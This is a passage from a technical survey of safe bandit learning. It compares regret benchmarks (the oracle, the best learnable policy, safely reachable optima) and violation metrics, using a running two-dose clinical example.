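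The example has a learning loss that stops growing, which is not always so. Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025), in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, work out two similar problems without a cost limit. A gambler chooses between two coins, knows what the two possible worlds are, but not which is real. In the symmetric version, the better coin wins with probability θ and the worse one with probability 1 − θ, so a toss of either coin is equally informative. Here the best policy simply plays the coin that currently looks better. Starting from even odds, its regret against an agent that knows the world approaches

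$$\frac{1}{2\delta},\qquad \delta=2\theta-1,$$

as the horizon grows. With win probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 this comes to 1.25 wins, however long the game lasts.

In the other version, one coin is fair in both worlds, so tossing it reveals nothing about which world the gambler is in. The best policy's regret then grows with the logarithm of the horizon. A gambler who settles on the fair coin will never find out if this was a mistake, so the best policy tests the other coin for longer when more rounds remain, even after that coin has begun to look slightly worse. Hirling and colleagues solve the symmetric version exactly and this one approximately. In both versions, the best policy's regret is learning loss by definition.

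The low dose A is like the fair coin because giving it reveals nothing about B. The doctor's learning loss still stays bounded, because the safe mixture includes B from the first day. If the limit allowed only A at first, the doctor would learn nothing and the loss would keep growing.

### Safety judged by what the learner knows

The doctor's rule protects patients in both worlds, even if one is very unlikely. A looser rule would average the cost over the prior. Under the looser rule, B has an expected cost of 0.5, so the doctor may prescribe it with probability 0.75, which brings the expected cost to 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.4.

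In the high-cost world, however, the first patient's chance of nausea is 0.55, well above the limit. The doctor earns 0.725 there, while the oracle, which must respect the true limit, earns 0.55. In the low-cost world, the doctor earns 0.725 and the oracle earns 0.9. The two differences cancel, so the average regret for the first patient is zero.

For the second patient, regret against the oracle is negative. If the first patient took B without nausea, the probability of the high-cost world falls to 0.3, and the doctor may now prescribe B with probability 0.94. If B caused nausea, the probability of the high-cost world rises to 0.7, and the permitted share falls to 0.63. On average the doctor earns about 0.016 more than the oracle. The gain comes from breaking the true limit in one of the worlds, which the oracle is not allowed to do, rather than from skill. Under a rule of this kind, regret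 against the oracle can make a learner look better than it is, so the best policy under the same rule is the more sensible comparator.

*Fiduciary Bandits* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2020) studies such a rule for recommendation systems. Each user has a default action, the one that looks best before any data come in. The system may recommend a random mixture of actions, called a portfolio, if its expected reward is at least that of the default, given everything the system knows at that point. This lower bound on reward has the same form as an upper bound on cost, with negative reward as the cost.

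In their model, each action has one fixed reward, so a single trial reveals it without noise, but the order of trials still matters. In an example from the paper, the rewards of three actions are whole numbers drawn uniformly from 0–30, 0–20 and 0–10, so their means are 15, 10 and 5. The first user has to get action 1. If it turns out to be worth 8, action 3 alone would break the rule, but a mixture with at least 60% on action 2 has an expected reward of 8 or more, so the system can try action 3 on up to 40% of users. If action 1 is worth 12, no mixture of the other two qualifies, so the system has to recommend action 1 forever, even though action 2 has a 38% chance of being worth more than 12.

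Bahar and colleagues call a mechanism optimal if no other mechanism that obeys the rule earns a higher expected reward under the prior. This is the best learnable policy for their safety rule. They order four such optima, which differ only in how strictly the system has to look after each user:

- no guarantee at all;
- a mixture at least as good as the default in expectation;
- every single recommended action at least as good as the default in expectation;
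- always the action that looks best at the moment.

Each step down the list can only lower the optimum, sometimes by a lot. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to H and there are K actions, there are cases where dropping the guarantee on mixtures would multiply the long-run reward by at least

$$H\left(1-e^{-K/H}\right).$$

With a hundred actions and H = 100, this is a factor of 63, but worst cases like this one can be misleading. If the rewards are uniform and the default is only slightly better than the rest beforehand, the factor is at most 8/7.

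An oracle that knew all the rewards would recommend the best action from the start, without ever breaking the rule. With many users, the optimum without a guarantee earns as much per user as this oracle. The factor of 63 therefore measures learning loss, which in such a case grows in proportion to the number of users. With n users, the paper's algorithm comes within order KH²/n per user of the optimal safe mechanism, so its total avoidable loss stays bounded as n grows, even when its total loss against the oracle grows in proportion to n.

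*Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to a model with a safe action whose reward is known to be 0. In every round, the learner's mixture of actions must have an expected reward of at least 0 given the data so far. Because this rule depends on what the learner knows, the learner can check it and meet it with certainty in every round. Safety rules about the true parameters usually hold only with high probability.

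Suppose four other actions have normally distributed rewards with means 2, 1, −1 and −2 and a standard deviation of 1. A cautious learner would try the two promising actions by themselves. If both turned out to be negative, it would have to keep playing the safe action, because it would have nothing to offset the expected losses of the other two. A learner does better if it uses the promising actions to offset the expected losses from exploring the unpromising ones. For example, it can play the action with mean 2 with probability ⅓ and the one with mean −1 with probability ⅔. This mix is allowed because its expected reward is 0.

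Once the learner finds an action with a positive reward x, the budget is no longer a problem. The learner can mix this action with an untried one of mean −m, playing the untried one with probability x/(x + m), and repeat until the untried action is drawn. Choosing mixtures before finding a positive action is hard, because searching through all sets of untried actions takes time exponential in the number of those actions.

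Both this paper and *Efficient Individually Rational Recommender System under Stochastic Order* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2025) avoid the search if the unpromising actions can be ranked so that, for any reward level, a better-ranked action is at least as likely to reach it. The optimal plan then pairs any promising action with the best-ranked unpromising one, so the only real computation is sorting a list. Some plans always pair one promising action with one unpromising action and give the latter as much probability as the rule allows. The proof relies on the fact that, if no positive reward turns up, all such plans have the same probability of getting through every action before the promising ones run out. In the example with four actions, this probability is exactly ½.

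These papers come close to a full theory of the best safe learnable policy, but only by assuming that rewards are noiseless. Bahar and colleagues say that the definition of safety extends readily to noisy rewards with a prior. The optimal algorithms are harder to extend, because a single trial would no longer be enough to determine an action's value.

### Comparators between the oracle and the learner

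A comparator can also have more information than the learner but less than the oracle. Information relaxation is a systematic way to construct such comparators. *Information Relaxation and A Duality-Driven Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (2020) traces the idea to Rockafellar and Wets, who in 1976 penalized decisions that use information about the future. Brown, Smith and Sun developed it into a general method in 2010.

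Min, Maglaras and Moallemi (2018), in *Thompson Sampling with Information Relaxation Penalties*, apply the method to bandits with a prior and no cost limit. They let the comparator see the true means and all future rewards before it acts, but subtract a penalty from its reward for using this information. The penalty must average zero for any agent that relies only on past observations. The comparator could ignore its foresight and follow the best learnable policy, with an average penalty of zero, so its expected reward after the penalty is at least as high as that policy's. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds* (2017) points out that this upper bound can be quite weak without a penalty.

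A heavier use of penalties brings the comparator closer to the learner. Suppose there are two rounds and two actions. One always pays 0.5. The other pays 1 with a probability that is either 0.9 or 0.1, equally likely, and otherwise 0. The comparators of Min and colleagues then earn the following:

| What the comparator can use | Expected net reward |
|---|---|
| Every future reward, with no penalty | 1.455 |
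| The true means (the oracle) | 1.40 |
| The estimates that T − 1 trials of each action would give | 1.32 |
| Advance knowledge of how its estimates will change | 1.16 |
| Past observations only (the best learnable policy) | 1.16 |

With T = 2, the oracle plays the uncertain action twice if its success probability is 0.9 and otherwise takes 0.5 twice, for an expected reward of 2 × (½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5) = 1.40. The next comparator gets the result of one trial before its two rounds. A success puts the estimated success probability at 0.82 and a failure at 0.18, so the expected reward is 2 × (½ × 0.82 + ½ × 0.5) = 1.32. The best learnable policy must use its first round for the trial, which yields 0.5 on average. It plays the uncertain action again only after a success, so its expected reward is 0.5 + ½ × 0.82 + ½ × 0.5 = 1.16.

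The comparator in the fourth row knows beforehand how each trial will turn out, but the penalty reduces its reward for a trial to what a learner without this knowledge would have expected at that point. A first trial of the uncertain action therefore earns 0.5 even if the comparator knows it will succeed. The comparator still has the advantage of knowing which action will be worth repeating. In this small problem that advantage adds nothing to its total reward, because a learner loses nothing by trying the uncertain action first. In larger problems it usually adds something.

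Min and colleagues prove that the order of the last four rows holds for every prior and horizon. They also show that there is always an ideal penalty, which lowers the comparator's reward to exactly that of the best learnable policy. Computing this penalty requires the value of that policy, so it doesn't make the value easier to find. The comparators in between are easier to compute. For each simulated scenario, the oracle's reward takes a number of steps proportional to K, and the reward of the comparator in the fourth row takes about KT².

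In one simulation by Min and colleagues, which had no safety rule, five actions had very different noise levels and the horizon was 500 rounds. The best algorithm earned 88% as much as the oracle but 94% as much as the comparator in the fourth row. More than half of its shortfall against the oracle was therefore learning loss, and the true share may be higher, since even this comparator uses information that a learner cannot have. In ordinary bandits, the share of the shortfall that is learning loss depends on the horizon. Min and colleagues cite a 1987 result of Lai that the best learnable policy's Bayesian regret grows at least as fast as log² T.

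The argument for the upper bound would also work with a cost limit. In each round, the comparator would have to choose a mixture that a learner with the same past observations could certify as safe. It could then still use the best safe policy, with no penalty on average.

### The case for keeping the oracle

Most papers on safe bandits use the oracle as the comparator, for good reasons. The best learnable policy seems fairer, though, because it separates regret caused by unavailable information from regret caused by the learner's poor choices.

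The learning loss depends on the prior. For a doctor who considers the high-cost world 90% likely, the average learning loss in the two-world example is at least 0.95, compared with 4.75 at even odds. Two researchers with different priors could therefore watch the same doctor treat the same patients and disagree about how much of the regret was avoidable. In simulations with two actions, Kleine Buening and colleagues found that the best policy's Bayesian regret was highest when both actions had the same prior. A researcher who wanted an algorithm to look good could choose such a prior and attribute the regret to the problem.

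The other practical obstacle is computation. The oracle only has to solve a small optimisation problem. Dynamic programming can find the best learnable policy in principle, but Russo and Van Roy note that computing it, or even storing it, is generally infeasible. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the horizon, because a plan must specify an action for every possible history. Bandits with independent actions and discounted rewards are a famous exception. The Gittins index scores each action separately, and the best policy plays the action with the highest score. A limit on mixtures links the actions, so this solution does not carry over directly.

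There is also a theoretical argument. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the choice of comparator makes no difference to a policy's worst case:

$$\max_{w} R(\pi,w)\;=\;\max_{\beta} L(\pi,\beta)\;=\;\max_{\beta} R(\pi,\beta).$$

Bayesian regret is an average of regrets over worlds, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and Bayes-optimal regret never exceeds Bayesian regret. Some priors put all their probability on one world. Under such a prior there is nothing left to learn, so the best learnable policy is the oracle and all three regrets are equal. The three therefore have the same worst case, and a researcher who wants a guarantee for every possible world can use the oracle and avoid choosing a prior.

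The same paper shows that if the number of possible worlds is finite, the lowest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve against the oracle equals the learning loss under the least favourable prior. So a lower bound on the regret that every algorithm must have in some world is a bound on the loss that comes from missing information.

Recent work on safe control still uses the oracle. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (2026) measures regret against a "parameter-aware oracle" over repeated episodes. Its controller estimates an unknown number, then acts as if the number lay at the cautious end of the margin of error. With probability at least 1 − δ, it stays safe in every episode. The bound on its regret includes the entire reward of the first episode, in which it has no data, and for each later episode the reward it could lose from an error of twice the margin. Some of this loss is unavoidable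 and some is due to the controller's caution, but the bound doesn't separate the two.

A safety rule can make the two worst-case regrets differ. The proof that they are equal relies on the comparator becoming the oracle when its prior puts all its probability on one world. This holds if safety is required only in worlds with positive prior probability. If safety is required in every world, a comparator whose prior puts all its probability on the low-cost world must still behave safely in the high-cost one. Like any other safe doctor, it has to treat at least 27 patients on average before it may give everyone B. The first doctor's worst-case regret is then 10.5 against the oracle but at most 1 against the best safe policy.

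## What can be reached without ever breaking the constraint

In the two-world example, the doctor can learn about the high dose B because the limit applies to the policy as a whole, so the doctor can give B to half the patients from the first day. If every dose has to respect the limit, the doctor may never be able to give B. In that case the learner can never match the oracle's reward, so some researchers instead compare it with the best action it could reach through safe steps.

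### A dose the doctor may never try

As before, B makes either 30% or 70% of patients ill and the threshold is 0.4, but now each dose the doctor prescribes must itself have an expected cost of at most 0.4. In the high-cost world this rules out B, so the oracle gives everyone A, and a doctor who does the same has no regret. In the low-cost world the oracle gives everyone B and earns 0.9 per patient. A cautious doctor who can't tell which world is real never tries B and earns only 0.2 per patient, so regret grows by 0.7 per patient for as long as the trial runs.

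No safe doctor can do noticeably better. Suppose the doctor is allowed at most a 1% chance of ever prescribing B in the high-cost world. Until the first prescription of B, all the data come from patients on A, which behaves identically in both worlds. The chance of ever prescribing B is therefore the same in both worlds, at most 1%. The expected regret in the low-cost world is then at least 0.99 × 0.7 ≈ 0.69 per patient, or about 6,900 over 10,000 patients. With a limit on the policy as a whole, the total was about 10.5. Nearly all of the new regret is learning loss.

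Pacchiano and colleagues noted in 2024 that no algorithm can solve the problem if the actions are unrelated and each one must be safe. When mixtures are not allowed, they assume that the set of actions is star-convex, meaning that it contains the whole line from the safe action to every other action. This assumption makes the oracle's performance attainable.

A medium dose shows why related actions help. If the response is linear, the dose (½, ½) makes 20% of patients ill in the low-cost world and 40% in the high-cost world, so it is safe in both. The doctor can give it to everyone from the start and use the nausea rate to work out which world is real. In the low-cost world, the regret is 0.35 per patient until the evidence is strong enough, and zero after that.

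### The safely reachable set

Many practical problems lie between these two cases. Their costs don't follow a known formula, but similar actions have similar costs. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from actions known to be safe and uses this similarity to find more. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig extended it to several constraints and used it to tune the controller of a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. Each action is a controller setting, and a bad setting can damage the aircraft.

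The safety margin q(x) of an action x is τ minus its expected cost, so x is safe if q(x) ≥ 0. The learner starts with a seed $S_0$, a set of actions it knows to be safe. It also knows a smoothness constant L such that the margins of two actions at distance D differ by at most L·D. If the learner knew the exact margin of a safe action y, it could certify as safe every action within a distance q(y)/L of y.

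Because of noise, no finite number of trials gives the exact margin. The definition therefore allows for an error of ε, and one round of expansion turns a set S of certified actions into

$$R_\varepsilon(S)=S\cup\{x:\ q(y)-\varepsilon-L\,\lVert x-y\rVert\ge 0\ \text{ for some } y\in S\}.$$

With several constraints, a new action must pass this test for each of them. The learner can then try the new actions, measure their margins and expand again. The safely reachable set $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$ is the result of repeating this expansion until it adds no new actions. The reachable optimum is the highest expected reward in this set.

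The true margins are unknown, so SafeOpt uses confidence intervals. It certifies an action only if the lower end of the interval for a nearby action's margin is high enough. Among the certified actions that could be the best or could help certify new ones, it tries the one whose reward or margin is most uncertain.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action the algorithm tries is safe and, after a finite number of trials, the action it recommends is within ε of the reachable optimum. Their bound on the number of trials grows with the size of the reachable set, and halving ε at least quadruples it. They do not compare the algorithm with the best safe action overall because, as they say, an algorithm cannot in general find that action without risking a violation.

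The guarantee covers the recommended action but not the reward earned during the trials. A learner that switched to the recommendation after the required number of trials would from then on lose at most ε per round compared with the reachable optimum, but it could lose much more compared with the oracle.

### Six points on a line

Suppose six actions lie at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 on a line. The learner knows that the action at 0 is safe and that L = 1, and it can measure margins to within ε = 0.1.

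| Point | True margin | Certifies points within | Reachable from 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | yes (seed) |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | yes |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | yes |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | no |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | no |
| 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | no |

From point 0 the learner can certify 0.5, and from 0.5 it can certify 1. At point 1 the margin is 0.4, so the learner can be sure only about actions up to 1.3. The next action is at 1.5, so certification stops at 1, even though all six points are safe. Exact measurements wouldn't help, because a margin of 0.4 at point 1 is compatible with a margin of −0.1 at point 1.5.

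Suppose point 1 has an expected reward of 0.5, the highest of the first three, and point 2.5 has 0.9, the highest of all. A learner that has settled on point 1 has a regret of 0.4 per round against the oracle and zero against the reachable optimum. The zero means that no learner with the same knowledge could safely do better, and the 0.4 is the expected reward lost each round because the learner doesn't know the hidden parameter.

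The reachable optimum depends on the seed as well as the problem. If the learner had started at 2.5, it could have certified 2 and then 1.5, and the reachable optimum would have been 0.9. In the two-dose problem, the only reachable action is A, so a doctor who prescribes A forever has zero regret against the reachable optimum without learning anything. Low regret against the reachable optimum can therefore be the result of a poor seed.

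In the example, the learner is stuck because the actions are too far apart. If there were an action every 0.1, with margins interpolated linearly from the table, the learner could cross the whole range in small steps. It could also get past the gap if the constraint applied to the policy's expected margin instead of to each action. Point 2.5 is 2.5 away from the seed, so its margin is at least 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. A learner that knew the seed's margin could play point 2.5 with probability 0.4 and the seed with probability 0.6 from the first round, since the expected margin would be at least 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.

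### How assumptions change what is reachable

The smoothness constant L is an assumption, and it affects the comparator as well as the learner. With L = 1.5, the learner in the example could certify only points 0 and 0.5, so the reachable optimum would fall below 0.5 and the learner could earn less without its regret increasing. If L is too small, the learner might certify an unsafe action. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) note that the constant is hard to choose in practice, and their method does not use it.

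Bottero and colleagues instead use a Gaussian process, which SafeOpt also uses for its confidence intervals. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its kernel determines how closely the values at any two points are related. Given some measurements, it provides an estimate and a standard deviation for the margin at every point, including points the learner has never tried. Bottero and colleagues certify an action if the estimate minus a multiple of the standard deviation is at least zero. Their reachable set is again built by repeated expansion from the seed, but the Gaussian process determines how far each expansion goes.

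Under strong enough assumptions, the learner can get close to the true optimum. In *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020) compare their learner with the best action whose margin is at least ε. They call the set of such actions "ε-reachable", but the definition does not involve the seed. In the six-point example with ε = 0.1, this set contains all six points, so the comparator earns 0.9.

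Their algorithm plays random actions from the seed for a fixed number of rounds, then plays the certified action with the highest upper bound on its reward, as UCB does. The first phase has to be long enough to certify the comparator's action x*. Certification is guaranteed once the confidence interval for the margin of x* extends at most ε/2 either side of its estimate. The true margin is at least ε, so the estimate is then at least ε/2 and the lower end of the interval is at least zero. The regret of the first phase grows in proportion to its length, and Amani and colleagues prove that total regret grows more slowly than T.

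This works only if trials in the seed reduce the uncertainty about x*. With a kernel that treats doses A and B as unrelated, no first phase would be long enough.

The assumptions must also be true. In the six-point example, the margins at 0, 0.5 and 1 lie on a straight line. A learner that assumed the margin was linear would predict −0.5 at point 2.5 and rule out the best action. If the true margins had curved downwards instead of upwards, the same learner might have certified an unsafe action.

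### Searching for separate safe regions

A finer grid doesn't help when the actions between two safe regions really are unsafe. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem for robots. In SafeOpt, the learner picks a setting and finds out after the trial whether it was safe. But a robot's trial takes time, so the learner can watch the robot and switch to a backup setting before anything goes wrong.

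GoSafe works in three stages:

1. It runs SafeOpt from the usual starting position, until it can neither certify new settings nor improve on the best one.
2. It starts the robot from other positions as well, to learn from which states each backup setting can still keep it safe.
3. It tries settings it has not certified, and switches to a backup if the robot approaches the edge of the states from which a backup is known to work.

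When the third stage finds a new safe region, the algorithm returns to the first two stages to explore it. Running the third stage before the second would force the algorithm to interrupt many trials, because it would know few states from which it could recover.

Baumann and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, GoSafe finds the best safe setting overall while avoiding failures with high probability. They tested it on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a rotating arm has to keep upright. The method assumes that the learner can observe the robot's state, that it changes smoothly, and that there is time to intervene. A doctor could perhaps do something similar with a slow infusion, but not with a pill, which the doctor can't withdraw once the patient has swallowed it. GoSafe overcomes SafeOpt's limit because the learner receives information during a trial, which the standard bandit model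 doesn't allow.

### When safe learning must fail

These examples suggest that, in general, a safe learner is stuck if its safe actions earn too little and reveal nothing about the other actions. Sridharan and Yoo (2025), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, quantify this condition. Their learner observes the constraint only through noise, but after each round it sees how much every action would have earned, so the difficulty they measure comes only from the hidden constraint.

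In each round, the learner keeps all the cost functions that fit the data so far. The optimistic set contains the actions that are safe under at least one of them, and the pessimistic set $P_t$ contains those that are safe under all of them. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes a policy $\tilde\pi_t$ on the optimistic set, which may be unsafe. The learner has to replace it with a policy on the pessimistic set. Let $w_t(x)$ be the largest disagreement between the remaining cost functions about action x. If the rewards are fixed and known, the complexity measure is

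$$V_\kappa(t)=\min_{\pi\text{ on }P_t}\Big\{\,r(\tilde\pi_t)-r(\pi)-\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[w_t(x)]\Big\}.$$

This is the reward lost by playing safely, minus a credit for the information the safe action can provide. The constant κ > 0 sets how much reward a unit of information is worth.

In the two-world problem with a limit on each dose, the pessimistic set contains only A, whose cost is the same in both worlds. If the algorithm proposes B, then $V_\kappa$ = 0.9 − 0.2 − κ × 0 = 0.7 for every κ, which equals the loss per patient found above. With the medium dose, whose cost differs between the worlds by 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, $V_\kappa$ is at most 0.9 − 0.55 − 0.2κ, which is zero or less once κ reaches 1.75. The doctor still loses 0.35 per patient at first, but gains information.

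Sridharan and Yoo prove that a learner's regret is at most the sum of three terms, apart from a small term for chance:

- the total of $V_\kappa(t)$ over all rounds;
- κ times a bound on the total disagreement the learner can encounter;
- the regret of the ordinary learning algorithm.

For linear constraints, the bound in the second term grows like d√T, up to logarithmic factors. So if some fixed κ keeps $V_\kappa$ at or below zero and the ordinary algorithm's regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's reward per round approaches the oracle's.

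In the opposite case, where the average of $V_\kappa(t)$ stays above zero for some κ as T grows, their lower bound shows that no algorithm that is safe in every round with high probability can have regret that grows more slowly than T. Sridharan and Yoo (2024) explain why in the first version of the paper. In this case, there must be a set P* of safe actions that contains the seed and has two properties. Knowing the costs in P* exactly would not let the learner certify any action outside it as safe, and every action in P* has a reward at least c* > 0 below that of the best safe action. Even with all of P* as its seed, which can only help, the learner loses at least c* in every round. In the six-point example, P* consists of the points 0, 0.5 and 1, and c* is 0.4.

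The lower bound applies more narrowly than the upper bound. It assumes that rewards are fixed and that every unsafe action earns exactly as much as the best safe one. The second assumption prevents the proposed policy from beating the oracle by breaking the limit, which would make $V_\kappa$ positive even for a learner with nothing left to learn. The result is also asymptotic. It identifies problems in which a safe learner never catches up with the oracle, but it does not show how long catching up takes in the others.

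The seed can matter more than the complexity of the constraint. In one of Sridharan and Yoo's examples, the cost is ⟨x, $\mu^*$⟩ with $\mu^*$ of length at most 1, the threshold is zero, and the only known safe action is the zero vector. Linear constraints are among the easiest to learn, but the zero vector costs zero whatever $\mu^*$ is, so the learner learns nothing by playing it and must keep playing it forever. If the threshold is b > 0 instead, every action of length at most b is safe, and the learner can use these actions to measure the cost in every direction. For a convex set of actions and linear rewards, Sridharan and Yoo obtain a regret of order (d/b)√T, up to logarithmic factors.

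The measure $V_\kappa$ no longer appears in their bounds if the learner only has to keep the total violation growing more slowly than T. The learner can then play the proposed policy without replacing it, because playing an unsafe action also reveals its cost. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) also allows violations up to a rate the user sets, but its method still needs a safe seed. A doctor who could break the limit for 1% of patients could give B to 100 out of 10,000, which is more than enough to distinguish a nausea rate of 30% from one of 70%.

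## Measures of performance and safety

A safe learner's measured performance depends on how its lost reward and excess cost are added up. For example, a doctor might give drug B to 100 of 10,000 patients and drug A to the rest. If B makes a patient ill with probability 0.7 and the limit for every dose is 0.4, each prescription of B exceeds the limit by 0.3, for a total violation of 30. But A is 0.3 below the limit. If this counts as credit, the total becomes 30 − 9,900 × 0.3 = −2,940, and the doctor appears far more cautious than necessary.

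### Scores for reward and safety

Write $c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\langle x,\mu^*\rangle$ for the expected cost of a policy π. Two quantities describe each round:

$$g_t=r(\pi_t^*)-r(\pi_t),\qquad e_t=c(\pi_t)-\tau .$$

The reward gap $g_t$ is positive when the learner earns less than the oracle. The excess cost $e_t$ is positive when the learner breaks the limit. The positive part $[z]_+$ equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Most scores in the literature are built from these pieces:

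| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Signed regret | $\sum_t g_t$ |
| Positive-part regret | $\sum_t [g_t]_+$ |
| Aggregate violation | $\sum_t e_t$ |
| Positive-part violation | $\sum_t [e_t]_+$ |
| Violation beyond a tolerance ε | $\sum_t [e_t-\varepsilon]_+$ |
| Number of unsafe rounds | $\sum_t \mathbf 1\{e_t>0\}$ |
| Probability of any violation | $\Pr(e_t>0 \text{ for some } t\le T)$ |

Signed regret, the constrained regret defined earlier, lets rounds in which the learner beats the oracle offset rounds in which it falls short. Aggregate violation also lets cautious rounds offset unsafe ones. The positive-part scores do not allow this offsetting. From here on, "violation" alone means positive-part violation. If there are several limits, the usual convention is to take the largest excess in each round and sum these across rounds.

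*Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) uses these scores to distinguish two standards of safety. Hard enforcement requires zero violation with high probability, which a learner can achieve only if it knows a safe action at the start. Soft enforcement allows violation that grows more slowly than T, so the average excess per round goes to zero.

Two policies can have the same expected total violation but very different probabilities of any violation. The doctor above, who gives B to 100 patients, is certain to break the limit and has a violation of 30. Another doctor has a 1% chance of giving B to all 10,000 patients and otherwise gives everyone A. The expected violation is also 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.3 = 30, but the probability of any violation is only 1%. Hard enforcement with a 1% error probability allows the second doctor and rules out the first, although the second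 doctor's violation could be a hundred times as large.

Counting unsafe rounds does not measure how far each one exceeds the limit. With two doses this makes little difference, because each prescription of B adds exactly 0.3 to the violation. With a continuous range of doses it can matter a lot. A learner that prescribes a dose with an expected cost of 0.401 in all 100 rounds is unsafe in every round, but its total violation is only 0.1, or zero with a tolerance of ε = 0.01.

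In their paper on safe linear bandits, Chen and colleagues defend such a tolerance by arguing that health responds gradually, so a drop in liver function just above the agreed level has practically the same effect as one just below it. Allowing a tolerance differs from raising the limit because the oracle must still respect τ. If the limit rose by ε, the oracle would get more reward and the learner's regret would increase. In a later version of the paper, *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes*, Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama (2024) add that they made the penalty proportional to the excess only for convenience. Their analysis also works for other penalties that fall smoothly to zero as the excess does.

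### Four doctors and a hundred patients

The running example shows how much the scores can differ. When the cost limit of 0.4 applies to the policy as a whole, the oracle prescribes A (reward 0.2, cost 0.1) and B (reward 0.9, cost 0.7) equally often, for an average reward of 0.55 per patient. Suppose four doctors treat 100 patients each. One always prescribes A, one always prescribes B, one alternates between them, and one tosses a fair coin for each patient.

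| | Always A | Always B | Alternating | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed regret | 35 | −35 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive-part regret | 35 | 0 | 17.5 | 0 |
| Aggregate violation | −30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive-part violation | 0 | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Violation beyond ε = 0.1 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Unsafe rounds | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Probability of any violation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected patients on B | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
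| Expected cases of nausea | 10 | 70 | 40 | 40 |

The coin-tossing doctor plays the oracle's policy and so scores perfectly on every measure. Yet on average this doctor gives B to as many patients as the alternating doctor does, and makes as many of them ill. The two doctors' scores differ because the measures use each patient's risk when the doctor fixes the policy. Before the toss, that risk is 0.4 for everyone, while on the fixed schedule it is 0.1 for one patient and 0.7 for the next. If the patients arrived in random order, the schedule would also give each of them a risk of 0.4 before anyone knew their place in the queue. The violation of 15 therefore depends on when the risk became uneven and doesn't measure how many people fell ill.

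*Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) argues against comparing the learner with a mixture oracle, which can randomise between safe and unsafe actions as long as the average risk stays within the limit. In the paper's example, one action has a reward of ½ and no risk, and another has a reward of 1 and a risk of 1. If the limit is 0.4, the oracle plays the risky action 40% of the time. In a clinical trial, any learner with low regret against this oracle would therefore have to give the risky treatment to about 40% of patients, however long the trial runs. The paper instead compares the learner with the best single safe action, and evaluates each action the learner takes.

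In the running example, the best single safe action is A, with a reward of 0.2. Scored by the dose each patient receives, the four doctors now have these expected results:

| | Always A | Always B | Alternating | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed regret | 0 | −70 | −35 | −35 |
| Positive-part regret | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive-part violation | 0 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Combined score | 0 | 30 | 15 | 15 |

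The doctor who always prescribes A goes from a regret of 35 to a perfect record, and the doctor who flips a coin no longer has any advantage over the one who follows a schedule. Positive-part regret is zero for every doctor, because B earns more than the comparator and A earns the same, so the doctors differ only in their violation.

The last row is a score that Chen and colleagues propose in order to measure reward and safety with a single number. If $a_t$ is the action played and r° the reward of the best single safe action, it is

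$$\sum_t \max\{\,r^\circ-r(a_t),\ c(a_t)-\tau\,\}.$$

Any action other than the best safe one either earns less or breaks the limit, so every mistake adds to the score. With a finite list of actions, a low combined score also guarantees few unsafe rounds, since each unsafe round adds at least some fixed amount. But the formula treats a unit of lost reward and a unit of excess cost as equally bad. That may be acceptable when the reward is symptom relief and the cost is nausea, but it would be hard to defend if the cost were the probability of death.

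### Why regret needs a violation figure

The doctor who always prescribes B has the lowest signed regret in both tables and zero positive-part regret, so regret against a feasible oracle is meaningless without a violation figure. Violation is also not enough by itself, because a doctor who always prescribes A has zero violation without learning anything.

Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, simulate a building where a learner picks one of eight thermostat schedules each day to save energy. Discomfort, which measures how far and for how long the temperature leaves the comfortable range, must average at most 10 kelvin-hours per day. In one test, they capped the learner's penalty for discomfort at too low a value, and discomfort stayed near 29 kelvin-hours, almost three times the limit, for the entire run. The learner's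 energy score was 0.057, where lower is better, compared with 0.099 for the best policy within the limit, so the learner would have beaten the oracle by a wide margin if judged by regret alone.

How much a learner can gain by breaking the limit depends on the price of the constraint. Let v(τ) be the oracle's expected reward when the limit is τ. A policy with cost c > τ would be feasible under a limit of c, so it earns at most v(c). When the limit applies to the policy as a whole, v is concave, because mixing two policies mixes their rewards and costs in the same proportions. If λ* is the slope of v at τ, then v(c) is at most v(τ) + λ*(c − τ). In every round, therefore,

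$$r(\pi_t)-r(\pi_t^*)\ \le\ \lambda^*\,[e_t]_+ .$$

A learner can thus beat the oracle only in rounds in which it breaks the limit, and by at most λ* times the excess. Adding up the rounds gives

$$\sum_t[g_t]_+\ \le\ \sum_t g_t+\lambda^*\sum_t[e_t]_+ .$$

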